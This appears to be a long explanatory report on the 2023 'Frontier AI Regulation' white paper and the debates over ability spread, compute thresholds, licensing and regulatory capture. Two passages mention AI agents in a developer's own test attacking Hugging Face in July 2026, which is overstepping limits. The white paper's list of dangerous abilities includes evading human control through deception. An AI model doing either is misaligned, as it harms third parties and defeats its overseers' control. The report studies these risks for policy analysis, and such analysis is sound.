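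This is convincing for everyday harms such as fraud, where victims, banks and police can learn from each case. It is much less convincing for the harms that concern the white paper, such as a manufactured pandemic, which nobody would want to learn to prevent by trial and error.

### How fast abilities spread

Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one was vastly cheaper. Many more people could therefore misuse a dangerous model than could build it. The white paper gives five examples of how quickly models or their abilities had spread:

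| Original | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|--|--|--|--|
| StyleGAN, which makes realistic faces | People used its faces for fake social media accounts | Immediate | Nvidia published the model |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted its parameters on several websites | About a week | Users broke the terms of access for researchers |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | About 3 months | Stanford researchers trained LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model, for less than $600 |
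| GPT-3 | Gopher | About 7 months | DeepMind built a better model of its own |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | OpenFold | About 2 years | Researchers reproduced and published it |

The white paper estimated, from evidence on models that companies kept on their own servers, that others commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. Models could spread faster through theft, which might happen even before release.

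The table mixes different kinds of events. Meta had let researchers apply for LLaMA's parameters, and after the leak anyone could get the model itself. Alpaca was an attempt to imitate ChatGPT and could not necessarily do everything ChatGPT could. Gopher shows only that a second very rich company could match the first, and DeepMind did not release it to the public. The authors warned that the examples weren't necessarily typical and that some were harmless or beneficial.

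A better measure today is the gap between the best closed models and the best "open-weight" ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For an open-weight model with score $s$, released on date $t_{\text{open}}$, the lag at release is

$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{open}} - \min\{t : S(t) \ge s\}$$

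where $S(t)$ is the best score of any closed model available to the public by date $t$. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag on the day of release is more useful for comparison with the 2023 estimate because it is the time the follower took to catch up. That lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. All three are well below one to two years, and the public could download the models for free. Anderljung and colleagues were right about the direction but underestimated the speed.

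Other estimates of the lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average at four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, in which case indexes built on those tests understate the gap. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

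Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. How much damage the spread has done is less clear. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only that a user visit the attacker's website.

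In the autumn of 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, and that very little had changed more than a month after its release. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his view, though he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox example, someone still has to set up the website and attract victims. It is also unclear how many of October's discoveries were connected to open models. So far, dangerous abilities have spread faster than the white paper predicted, but the catastrophe some people feared has not followed.

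### Why rules for particular uses would miss some risks

Anderljung and colleagues thought rules for particular sectors were valuable, such as a medical device regulator's conditions for hospital software that includes a language model. But these rules only reach organisations that a regulator can identify and inspect, which leaves out terrorist groups. If a general-purpose model turns out to have a dangerous skill that nobody expected, people outside every regulated sector may already be using it, and only the developer could have acted before they started.

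The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this conclusion in a way the paper did not describe. The OpenAI agents were taking part in the company's own test, so rules about deploying AI in hospitals, banks or police forces would not have applied to them.

The speed at which abilities spread is more awkward for the argument. It is a good reason to act early, but it also limits what regulating the leading companies can achieve. If a government makes OpenAI withhold a dangerous ability and a foreign company publishes a model with the same ability a few months later, the rule has only delayed the ability's release by those months. The delay may be valuable, since defenders can use it to repair software, but the benefit is much smaller than that of keeping the ability out of circulation.

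The white paper partly acknowledges this in its list of uncertainties. Its proposals rely partly on the assumption that very capable models will continue to require a lot of resources. If millions of people could make one, the authors wrote, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to strengthen defences. In 2026 the assumption still holds for building the best models, which only a small number of well-funded companies do, but regulators can no longer infer much from it about who can obtain a nearly equivalent model.

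### A definition too vague for law

Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of the dangerous abilities that a frontier model "could" have:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon
- producing and spreading persuasive, personalised disinformation with very little human instruction
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented and catastrophic power
- evading human control through deception

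The authors chose "could" because many of the duties they proposed, such as testing, apply before anyone knows what a model can do. If the rules covered only models already known to be dangerous, a developer could avoid the duty to test by not testing. They didn't think any model in use at the time had abilities this dangerous, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might, so in practice the category was for models that nobody had built yet.

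Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models, even dangerous ones, out of their definition of frontier AI. They thought more targeted laws should deal with such systems. In a 2022 experiment, for example, researchers asked a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Someone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so is easier to hold liable. A general-purpose model that someone could adapt to the same end would still count as frontier AI.

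The reasoning about intent works for a model built to find poisons but not for every narrow model. A biologist might build a protein-folding model with good intentions, and an advanced version could still help someone design a weapon. Helen Toner of CSET and Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security, who ran a series of workshops on frontier regulation in the summer of 2023, listed such models as an open question, although Fist had also signed the white paper. The US executive order of October 2023 set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models.

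Anderljung and colleagues said that their definition was not precise enough for a law. "Broad" training data and "sufficiently dangerous" abilities are matters of judgement. A regulator could maintain a list of dangerous abilities, but might keep adding to it until it covered ordinary AI development too. A more basic difficulty was that they wanted developers to be able to tell before training whether the rules would apply, yet the definition depends on abilities that nobody can test until the model exists.

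The authors disagreed about how to define frontier AI. Some would have preferred to define it as work that aims at new and broad abilities, regardless of how dangerous it is. Toner and Fist also favoured this approach, noting that a category based on risk would eventually include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what most people mean by a frontier.

The choice matters more in 2026 than it did then. If regulators watch only the most advanced models, they may miss an open-weight model that is six months behind but very good at breaking into computers. Toner and Fist had allowed for a "thicker" frontier that would include some models behind the leaders. A definition based on danger would cover such a model for as long as it was dangerous, but someone would have to decide how long that was.

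### What $10^{26}$ FLOP means

Compute could serve as a legal threshold because a developer can calculate it in advance. A footnote in the white paper gave $10^{26}$ FLOP as a figure that might exceed what anyone had used by then, and an appendix used the same number as an example of such a threshold.

The rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$ shows how big such a model would be. Researchers at DeepMind had found that a developer gets the best results from a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. With $D = 20N$,

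$$C \approx 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

Setting $C$ to $10^{26}$ gives

$$N \approx \sqrt{\frac{10^{26}}{120}} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{11}$$

The model would have about 910 billion parameters and train on about 18 trillion tokens. It would be about five times the size of GPT-3, train on about 60 times as much text, and use a little over 300 times the compute. Training it on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each performing $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would take more than a year.

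Anderljung and colleagues put the cost at around $100 million or more for the compute alone. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run just described would cost about $460 million. At either price, no university laboratory or small company would cross the threshold by accident, which was part of its appeal. The threshold was also simple and objective, and the companies above it could afford to comply.

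*Frontier AI Regulation* used the compute figure in two ways that are easy to confuse. It treated models above the figure as possibly dangerous, which is a rough guess. It also exempted every model below the figure, so that small developers could be sure the rules didn't apply to them. The exemption can work even if compute is a poor measure of danger, as long as models below the figure are very unlikely to be dangerous.

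### The case against compute thresholds

Even that weaker requirement becomes harder to meet over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a developer could match a 2023 model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP using $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP three years later, and would be exempt. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to test results, much as many dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation.

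US law has had trouble with computing thresholds before. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recalls that US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its speed. Ordinary commercial machines soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls did very little. The paper also describes compute as a proxy for a proxy, since it stands in for ability, which stands in for risk. A rule based on compute can therefore easily drift from its purpose.

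Developers may also try to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist compared this to American banking, where the duty to report transactions above $10,000 has led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer might count compute in creative ways. Somebody else could also take a published model from just below the threshold and train it further. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this further training, and suggested some minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

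Sara Hooker of Cohere's research lab signed the white paper, but a year later she became one of the best-known critics of compute thresholds. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that thresholds as governments were then using them were short-sighted and likely to fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

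A newer difficulty is that models now gain a great deal from computation after training. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and an agent may work on a task for hours. Producing one token takes about $2N$ FLOP, so if the 910-billion-parameter model wrote ten million tokens while working on a problem, it would use

$$2 \times 9.1 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{7} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

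That is about one five-millionth of the threshold. A user could pay for a hundred times as much work, and perhaps get a much better result, without changing the model's training compute.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that rapid growth in inference computation could undermine governance based on training thresholds. In 2026, AISI found that agents appeared more capable when testers raised the limits on computing power, which is consistent with Ord's argument. Models with the same training compute may differ greatly in what they can do, and a single model's abilities may also vary greatly with the computing power available to run it.

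Some of the extra computation is part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem. A regulator can count this computation, but the simple $6ND$ estimate, which is based on the amount of training text, leaves out the computation used to generate the attempts.

Training compute is still useful despite these criticisms. A developer can estimate it before a model exists, which isn't possible with test scores or the number of users, and a very large training run is still a good reason for a regulator to ask questions. The criticisms are a much bigger problem for a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe. Toner and Fist had concluded in 2023 that thresholds could help but were unlikely to be enough over the longer term. Participants in their workshops suggested adding test scores, the cost of development or the number of users.

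### Where the word "frontier" came from

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI summit, the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe complained that ministers had let the AI industry set the agenda. He said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the risks on the programme were mostly imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for the source of the claim about the term. The earliest proper definition he could find was in the July white paper, most of whose authors didn't work for OpenAI.

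The exchange led Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, to write about the origins of the phrase in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). The *Oxford English Dictionary* has an example of "frontier technology" from 1955, about guided missiles. Nerlich found "frontier AI" in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, and in a 2019 article by Chinese researchers on AI in medicine. In these it simply meant advanced AI, usually with a hint of opportunity.

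People in the network were also using the phrase before July 2023, so OpenAI didn't coin it. Muehlhauser had written about "frontier AI models" in April, and in May Shevlane and colleagues had defined frontier models by their ability and novelty, without mentioning danger. The white paper added danger to the definition.

The British government was using that meaning within about two months. In April 2023 it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September this had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and officials explained the new name with a definition almost identical to one in a GovAI blog post about the white paper. The companies used the term less consistently. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, again leaving out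 danger.

Stilgoe was wrong about who invented the phrase, but his complaint about influence is harder to dismiss. Two of the three people who did the most writing and research for the white paper worked at OpenAI, which also published it on its website. Stilgoe and other critics wanted more attention for issues such as policing, workers' rights and AI's effect on the climate. The white paper did say governments should deal urgently with the risks of current systems and frontier regulation was only one part of the job. But the summit had limited room on its agenda, which focused on frontier AI.

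Gina Helfrich objected to the term "frontier AI" in *The harms of terminology* (2024). She argued that it rebranded large models that were already doing psychological, social and environmental harm, and that it drew attention away from those harms to hypothetical catastrophes. She also thought it evoked a colonial mindset, in which a few Western companies advance into new territory and people in poorer countries suffer much of the harm.

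## July 2023: the rules the white paper proposed and the dispute over licensing

Anderljung and colleagues described three "building blocks" from which a government could make a law: a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of making developers comply. They thought governments could start on standards and visibility straight away. Compliance measures could range from a voluntary certificate to a government licence, and most of the argument that followed was about the licence. In bills in 2026, members of Congress returned to the idea of approval before release.

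### Standards, visibility and compliance

Developers, academics and civil society groups would first try out safety practices together. The practices that worked would become national and international standards, and some might eventually become legal duties. European product law has worked in a similar way since the 1980s. The law might require a product to be "sufficiently robust", for example, and a technical standard would define what that means.

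Hardly any such standards existed for frontier models in 2023, and there were too few tests to base them on. Governments could help by funding research, giving academics computing power and requiring tests of the AI systems that governments buy. Anderljung and colleagues cited GovAI's May survey as evidence that experts supported the standards the white paper had in view. The survey was not very independent evidence, because several of its respondents had also signed or commented on the white paper.

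A regulator also needs to know what companies are building. It could invite developers to disclose information about their models or require them to, much as American securities law requires companies to file regular financial reports. It could audit developers itself or send in outside auditors, and it could protect whistleblowers who report safety problems. Some of this information would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the white paper advised regulators to collect only what they clearly need and to let few people see it. In Britain, where three leading companies had just promised the government early access to new models, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted companies to also tell officials how much compute they had used in training.

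The mildest way to encourage compliance was certification, in which a company volunteers to be assessed against the standards. Anderljung and colleagues thought this was a useful start but probably not enough. A government could also make the standards compulsory and have a supervisory authority enforce them. The authority could demand documents, inspect premises and order audits. It could publish the names of companies that broke the rules, as financial regulators do, and fine them.

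In extreme cases, the authority could bar a company from the market. The white paper gave the example of a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals cause billions of dollars of damage, while ignoring the regulator's explicit instructions. It left open which agency should have these powers.

### Permission to release and permission to train

A supervisory authority mostly acts after a company has broken the rules, whereas a licensing system requires the company to get permission before it acts, as drug makers, banks and power stations already must.

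Anderljung and colleagues distinguished two kinds of licence. To get a licence to deploy, a developer would have to show that a finished model met the safety standards, and would keep the licence only as long as the model continued to meet them. They compared this to medicines, which a company can sell only after proper testing.

A licence to develop would come earlier, before or during training. The developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and assessed the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons why a licence to deploy might come too late. Thieves could steal a model before its release. Staff and paid testers use models long before the public does, so the line between development and deployment is blurred. A company might also never release a model, and instead sell things it used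 the model to invent.

Licences to develop are rarer in other industries, but the white paper cites two American precedents. Anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under restrictions, because the research is itself dangerous. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

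The pathogen comparison only partly fits. Officials can list anthrax because they know what it does, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A licence to develop a model would therefore have to depend mostly on the developer's conduct, such as its security and its record. The white paper notes that a government could license the company instead of the activity, which seems to suit development better.

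The white paper described licensing as justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. It didn't specify how much evidence a government would need. This is awkward because it also argued that dangerous abilities can arrive without warning, so a government that waits for clear evidence may not get it until a disaster happens.

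The white paper also urged caution about strict rules of any kind. It warned that premature regulation could "risk ossification", meaning that the law might preserve early ideas about safety after researchers had found better ones. Heavy rules could also slow safety research. A regulator without enough expertise would depend on the companies for information, and even an expert regulator could end up strengthening the leading companies. The paper called for governments to counter this actively, for example by subsidising compliance for smaller developers.

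### Four standards and four levels of risk

Whatever method of enforcement a government chose, it would need something to enforce. Anderljung and colleagues suggested four standards for developers:

- assess each model's risks thoroughly, testing for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what its developer and users intend
- have outside experts examine it, with enough access, time and money to do the job properly
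- follow a set protocol that links the assessed risk to the conditions of release
- keep monitoring the model after release and reassess it when new information appears

Much of the protocol came from the May evaluation paper, but the protocol was more specific. The white paper also listed stricter rules that might follow later, such as avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next. GovAI's respondents had objected to this practice more than any other. A regulator could define a jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe.

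The protocol has four levels, each with an example from biology:

| Assessed risk | What the developer does | Example |
|--|--|--|
| No severe risk | Releases the model without extra restrictions | A chatbot that can answer primary-school biology questions and some secondary-school ones |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Monitors use closely and keeps the parameters from high-risk parties, perhaps for 12 months | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights |
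| Severe risks in some uses, safe in others | Releases it with the best available safeguards | An assistant that can help create vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain | Does not release it, protects it from theft and considers deleting it | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture |

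The vaccine assistant shows how the parts would fit together. Tests during training reveal that the model can predict which genetic changes would let a virus evade a vaccine, a skill useful to both a vaccine maker and someone planning an attack. The developer then has to work out how much the model adds to what people could already do, because Anderljung and colleagues counted a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk. If free software already made equally good predictions, the model might belong on a lower level.

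Suppose the model is much better than the free software. Outside virologists confirm this using the model with the tools customers would have, and the developer places it on the third level. The developer can then check customers' identities, restrict further training and reserve the dangerous function for vaccine researchers. It must also test whether these safeguards work, and it cannot publish the model's parameters.

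*Frontier AI Regulation* suggested repeating a lighter version of the assessment regularly, such as every three months. If users had since connected the assistant to a laboratory that takes orders online, and the assistant could now get a dangerous virus made, it would move to the fourth level. The developer would have to withdraw it, which is possible only if the model is still on the developer's own servers.

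Comparing each model with what is already available has a drawback that the white paper doesn't discuss. Suppose every new model raises the chance of a biological attack by 10% over what the models before it made possible. None of them looks alarming by that measure, but after ten releases the chance has risen by a factor of

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date instead of with the latest ones. But it would then have to restrict some models that add very little to the danger, and their developers would have good reason to complain.

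### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University had argued against licensing before the white paper came out. Their *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published on 10 June 2023, responded to OpenAI and others who had called for licences.

Narayanan and Kapoor first argued that malicious developers would not apply for a licence. A government could look for unlicensed training runs by making data centres report customers who use a great deal of computing power, but the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. As costs fell, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller users, and would need unprecedented cooperation from other countries. They concluded that licensing would delay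 malicious developers by a few years at most.

Their own figure allows a rough check. If costs fall by a factor of 44 every seven years, the time for a fall by a factor of $k$ is

$$t = 7 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln 44} \text{ years}$$

A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million after a little over four years and $1 million after about eight and a half. "A few years" is therefore a fair estimate if the regulator loses control once a run costs $10 million, but it is pessimistic if the regulator can keep track of developers until runs cost much less.

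Narayanan and Kapoor's other example was Falcon, one of the most capable open models at the time, which its developers trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. At the cloud prices Narayanan and Kapoor cited, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, those 553,000 or so chip-hours would cost between $800,000 and $2.3 million, though large customers usually pay less. But at the rate of useful work assumed earlier for these chips, Falcon's training took roughly $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a four-hundredth of the white paper's suggested threshold. Falcon therefore shows that many organisations could build a good model in 2023, but not that they could build the best one.

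Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of applications run on one model, they share its security flaws. A job applicant rejected by one employer's AI system may be rejected everywhere. Those companies would also decide what users can discuss with chatbots, and might influence what users believe.

A licensing rule could reduce competition even if it can't be fully enforced, because it could deter universities and small companies that obey the law without stopping criminals and foreign developers. The developers of the best open-weight models are now Chinese and don't need American permission to train them. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested regulating which models people in a country can use, expecting foreign companies to comply in order to reach a large market. This might work for a paid service,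 but it does little to control a model that anyone can download.

### Howard and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, attacked the proposals on 10 July, four days after the white paper appeared. His essay had begun as a review to find weaknesses in a draft that Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung had given him. Yonadav Shavit, another of the authors, helped him strengthen his criticism.

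Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, started from a point that the white paper largely accepted: nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will be harmless in every use. He argued that a government that insisted on safety would therefore have to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company that built it would still have the full model, and could study it, train it further and use it to build better ones. If AI became extremely powerful, those people would too, and they might become more powerful than the governments that were supposed to regulate them.

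Everyone else would then have a strong reason to train or steal a full model. Howard thought hundreds of companies could afford the roughly $100 million that a leading model cost. He also thought volunteers might pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers to train one together. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor personal computers, which Shavit's own paper on verifying training runs had called ethically unacceptable.

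Howard proposed regulating how people use AI instead. He wanted to hold users liable for harm they do with it, secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. He also wanted powerful models to be open, so that security researchers and biologists everywhere could use them for defence.

His weakest argument is about development. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model can't do harm until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a developer's own test, is a counterexample. If the test counts as a use, then rules about use would have to apply inside the developer's offices, and his position would be much closer to the white paper's. He also thought there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence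 by 2043 was below 1%. Progress since then has made that estimate very hard to defend.

The prediction about gaming computers hasn't come true for the best models, which still come from a few well-funded companies. His worry about insiders looks more accurate, because the leading companies now have stronger models than the ones they sell and use them for their own research. But this happened in the United States without a licensing system, so licensing can't be the main cause. Regulators might even have learned more about these models if companies had needed a licence to develop them.

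The white paper had acknowledged the danger of centralisation in a short paragraph near the end. It proposed that governments have the power to stop companies from abusing a dominant position, and to support wide access to useful, low-risk AI systems. Howard would have found that inadequate. He was mostly worried about who would control an extremely powerful model, and neither competition law nor wider access to weaker models gives the public much say in that.

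The two sides disagreed about whether powerful AI would help attackers or defenders more. Spreading the best models widely makes people safer if defenders gain more, but less safe if a single attacker with a model can do more damage than thousands of defenders can prevent. "Frontier AI Regulation" lists this question among its uncertainties and gives its answer less confidently than Howard gave his.

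GovAI's *Webinar* (2023), held that July, brought Howard together with Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and two of the white paper's lead authors, Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe. Anderljung and O'Keefe pressed Howard on whether he would still want an AI system to be open if it turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the right to vote. He replied that AI was not like an atomic bomb. He didn't address the possibility that he was wrong, which was the authors' main reason for wanting rules in advance.

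Some opponents feared the state more than the companies. Two of the white paper's authors, Anton Korinek and Gillian Hadfield, took part in a Brookings Institution webinar in September with Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation. Thierer wrote afterwards on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023) that policymakers risked a "war on computation". He argued that guarding against a hypothetical danger from AI could create a real danger of authoritarian control over computing and science. Anderljung and colleagues had also warned that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict AI. They asked what checks a regulator would need but left the question to others.

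### Borrowing from drug regulation

Other critics were open to some kind of approval but doubted that the US Food and Drug Administration's model would transfer to AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined what they called approval regulation, in which the government permits a product only after it passes a minimum of testing. They thought a simple version would suit frontier AI badly because a regulator would struggle to define the product and would face harms too uncertain to assign probabilities to.

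Drug approval covers a particular substance for a particular illness. It is less obvious what a regulator would be approving in an AI model, because developers keep updating it and customers add tools and find uses that nobody planned. The white paper's reassessments every three months were meant to deal with this, but they make the licence look more like the continuous supervision of a bank than drug approval.

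Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned that a powerful new AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies, and that officials could not easily apply the term "dangerous capabilities". It favoured incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, because these would let officials check companies' claims without a huge staff. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing alone would not provide effective oversight of language models, especially if it covered only the largest projects.

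*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that American law would complicate licensing but not rule it out. The First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or output, but governments could still regulate them. Due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. This matters because, under the white paper's scheme, a regulator could withdraw permission for a model already in use.

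Licensing also had supporters outside the AI companies. The youth organisation Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute backed a federal licensing system with several tiers in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which they argued could address both present and future harms.

Visibility, the white paper's second building block, drew far less opposition from the critics of licensing. In June 2023, two weeks after they rejected licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor called for generative AI companies to publish transparency reports. Howard also supported disclosure, though he was thinking mainly of how people deploy AI.

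### Regulatory capture and the company co-authors

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to it, because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise how little they know turn to experts, many of whom work for those firms.

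Howard pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. He thought a licensing board would be an easy target for capture because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the lobbying for licences as itself a form of capture. They expected that if the lobbying succeeded, companies would dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

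OpenAI staff had helped write the paper, and the company's chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency seven weeks earlier. The claim that the paper recommended licensing to keep out competitors is an inference from these connections. No document that has come to light shows it, and the text gives it little support. The paper warned that licensing could entrench the leading companies and advised against licensing the models of the day, which would hardly have been necessary if it had been written to protect OpenAI.

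*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) discusses a subtler kind of influence, capture through ideas, in which officials come to see a problem as the industry does. Its examples include technology executives who offered Congress industry-friendly interpretations of AI's risks. This kind of capture doesn't require a selfish motive, since people who work on frontier models every day may sincerely believe that these models are the most important thing to regulate. Such influence would be hard to prove or disprove from the white paper, because researchers with no company ties had been saying the same thing for years.

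Anderljung and colleagues listed regulatory capture among the risks of their own proposal. To reduce it, they suggested bringing many interest groups into rulemaking, using independent experts, rotating officials between jobs, and making former regulators wait before they work for the companies they regulated. They also recommended detailed consultation with academics and civil society before governments implemented any of the proposals. Yet they concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Howard quoted this line and replied that perhaps uncertainty should impede immediate action.

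### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

The argument about influence soon spread from the companies to the philanthropists. On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon's investigation of Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder.

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022, with nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system with Josh Hawley, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

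Open Philanthropy had also given large sums to think tanks that advised Washington on AI. The RAND Corporation received more than $15 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and CSET had received $97 million since its launch. The Center for a New American Security, where one of the white paper's authors worked, had also received several grants.

The funder also had ties to the companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to the company's president. The white paper thanks Muehlhauser and Karnofsky for feedback.

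Bordelon found that Jeff Alstott of RAND had emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups on 19 April 2023. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. Two days before the email, Muehlhauser had written that experts were beginning to draft the details of such ideas. So some congressional staff had seen a licensing plan nearly a month before Sam Altman proposed licences in public, and eleven weeks before the white paper.

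Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might legislate on AI only once and use that chance to address speculative dangers. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

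Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't select fellows for their views on long-term risk and didn't direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. However, Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and RAND said donors could not influence its conclusions.

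Bordelon documented the fellows' funding and jobs, but not what the fellows changed. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, and other offices described their fellows as supervised junior staff or said they worked mainly on other subjects. Fortune (2023) overstated the secrecy when it called the influence covert. Alstott's proposal was hidden, but Bordelon had found much of his information about the fellows on Horizon's own website.

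Levine also disputed that licensing would help OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources and leave start-ups free, whereas Raji thought only a few companies could cope with a licence. Levine and Raji were talking about different competitors. Levine's exemption would help a start-up far below the compute threshold, but one that wanted to cross it would first have to satisfy the regulator, while its larger rivals already had lawyers and a record of compliance. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add only 5% to a $100 million training run, so a long delay or a refusal would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

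The companies didn't agree about licensing either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it in June because it looked like "picking winners". He had also given feedback on both the white paper and Howard's essay. This makes it harder to argue that the network was simply carrying out the industry's wishes.

Both sides thought Congress had too little technical expertise. The white paper called for governments to hire more experts to avoid capture by companies, and Zwetsloot defended Horizon on the same grounds. But if a philanthropist pays for the experts, officials may depend less on the companies but more on the philanthropist. Permanent government staff would avoid this, and Zwetsloot said he hoped they would one day make programmes like his unnecessary.

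In October 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy indirectly funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, through Rethink Priorities, but that the founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation was paying for his organisation himself.

### Studies of the AI safety community

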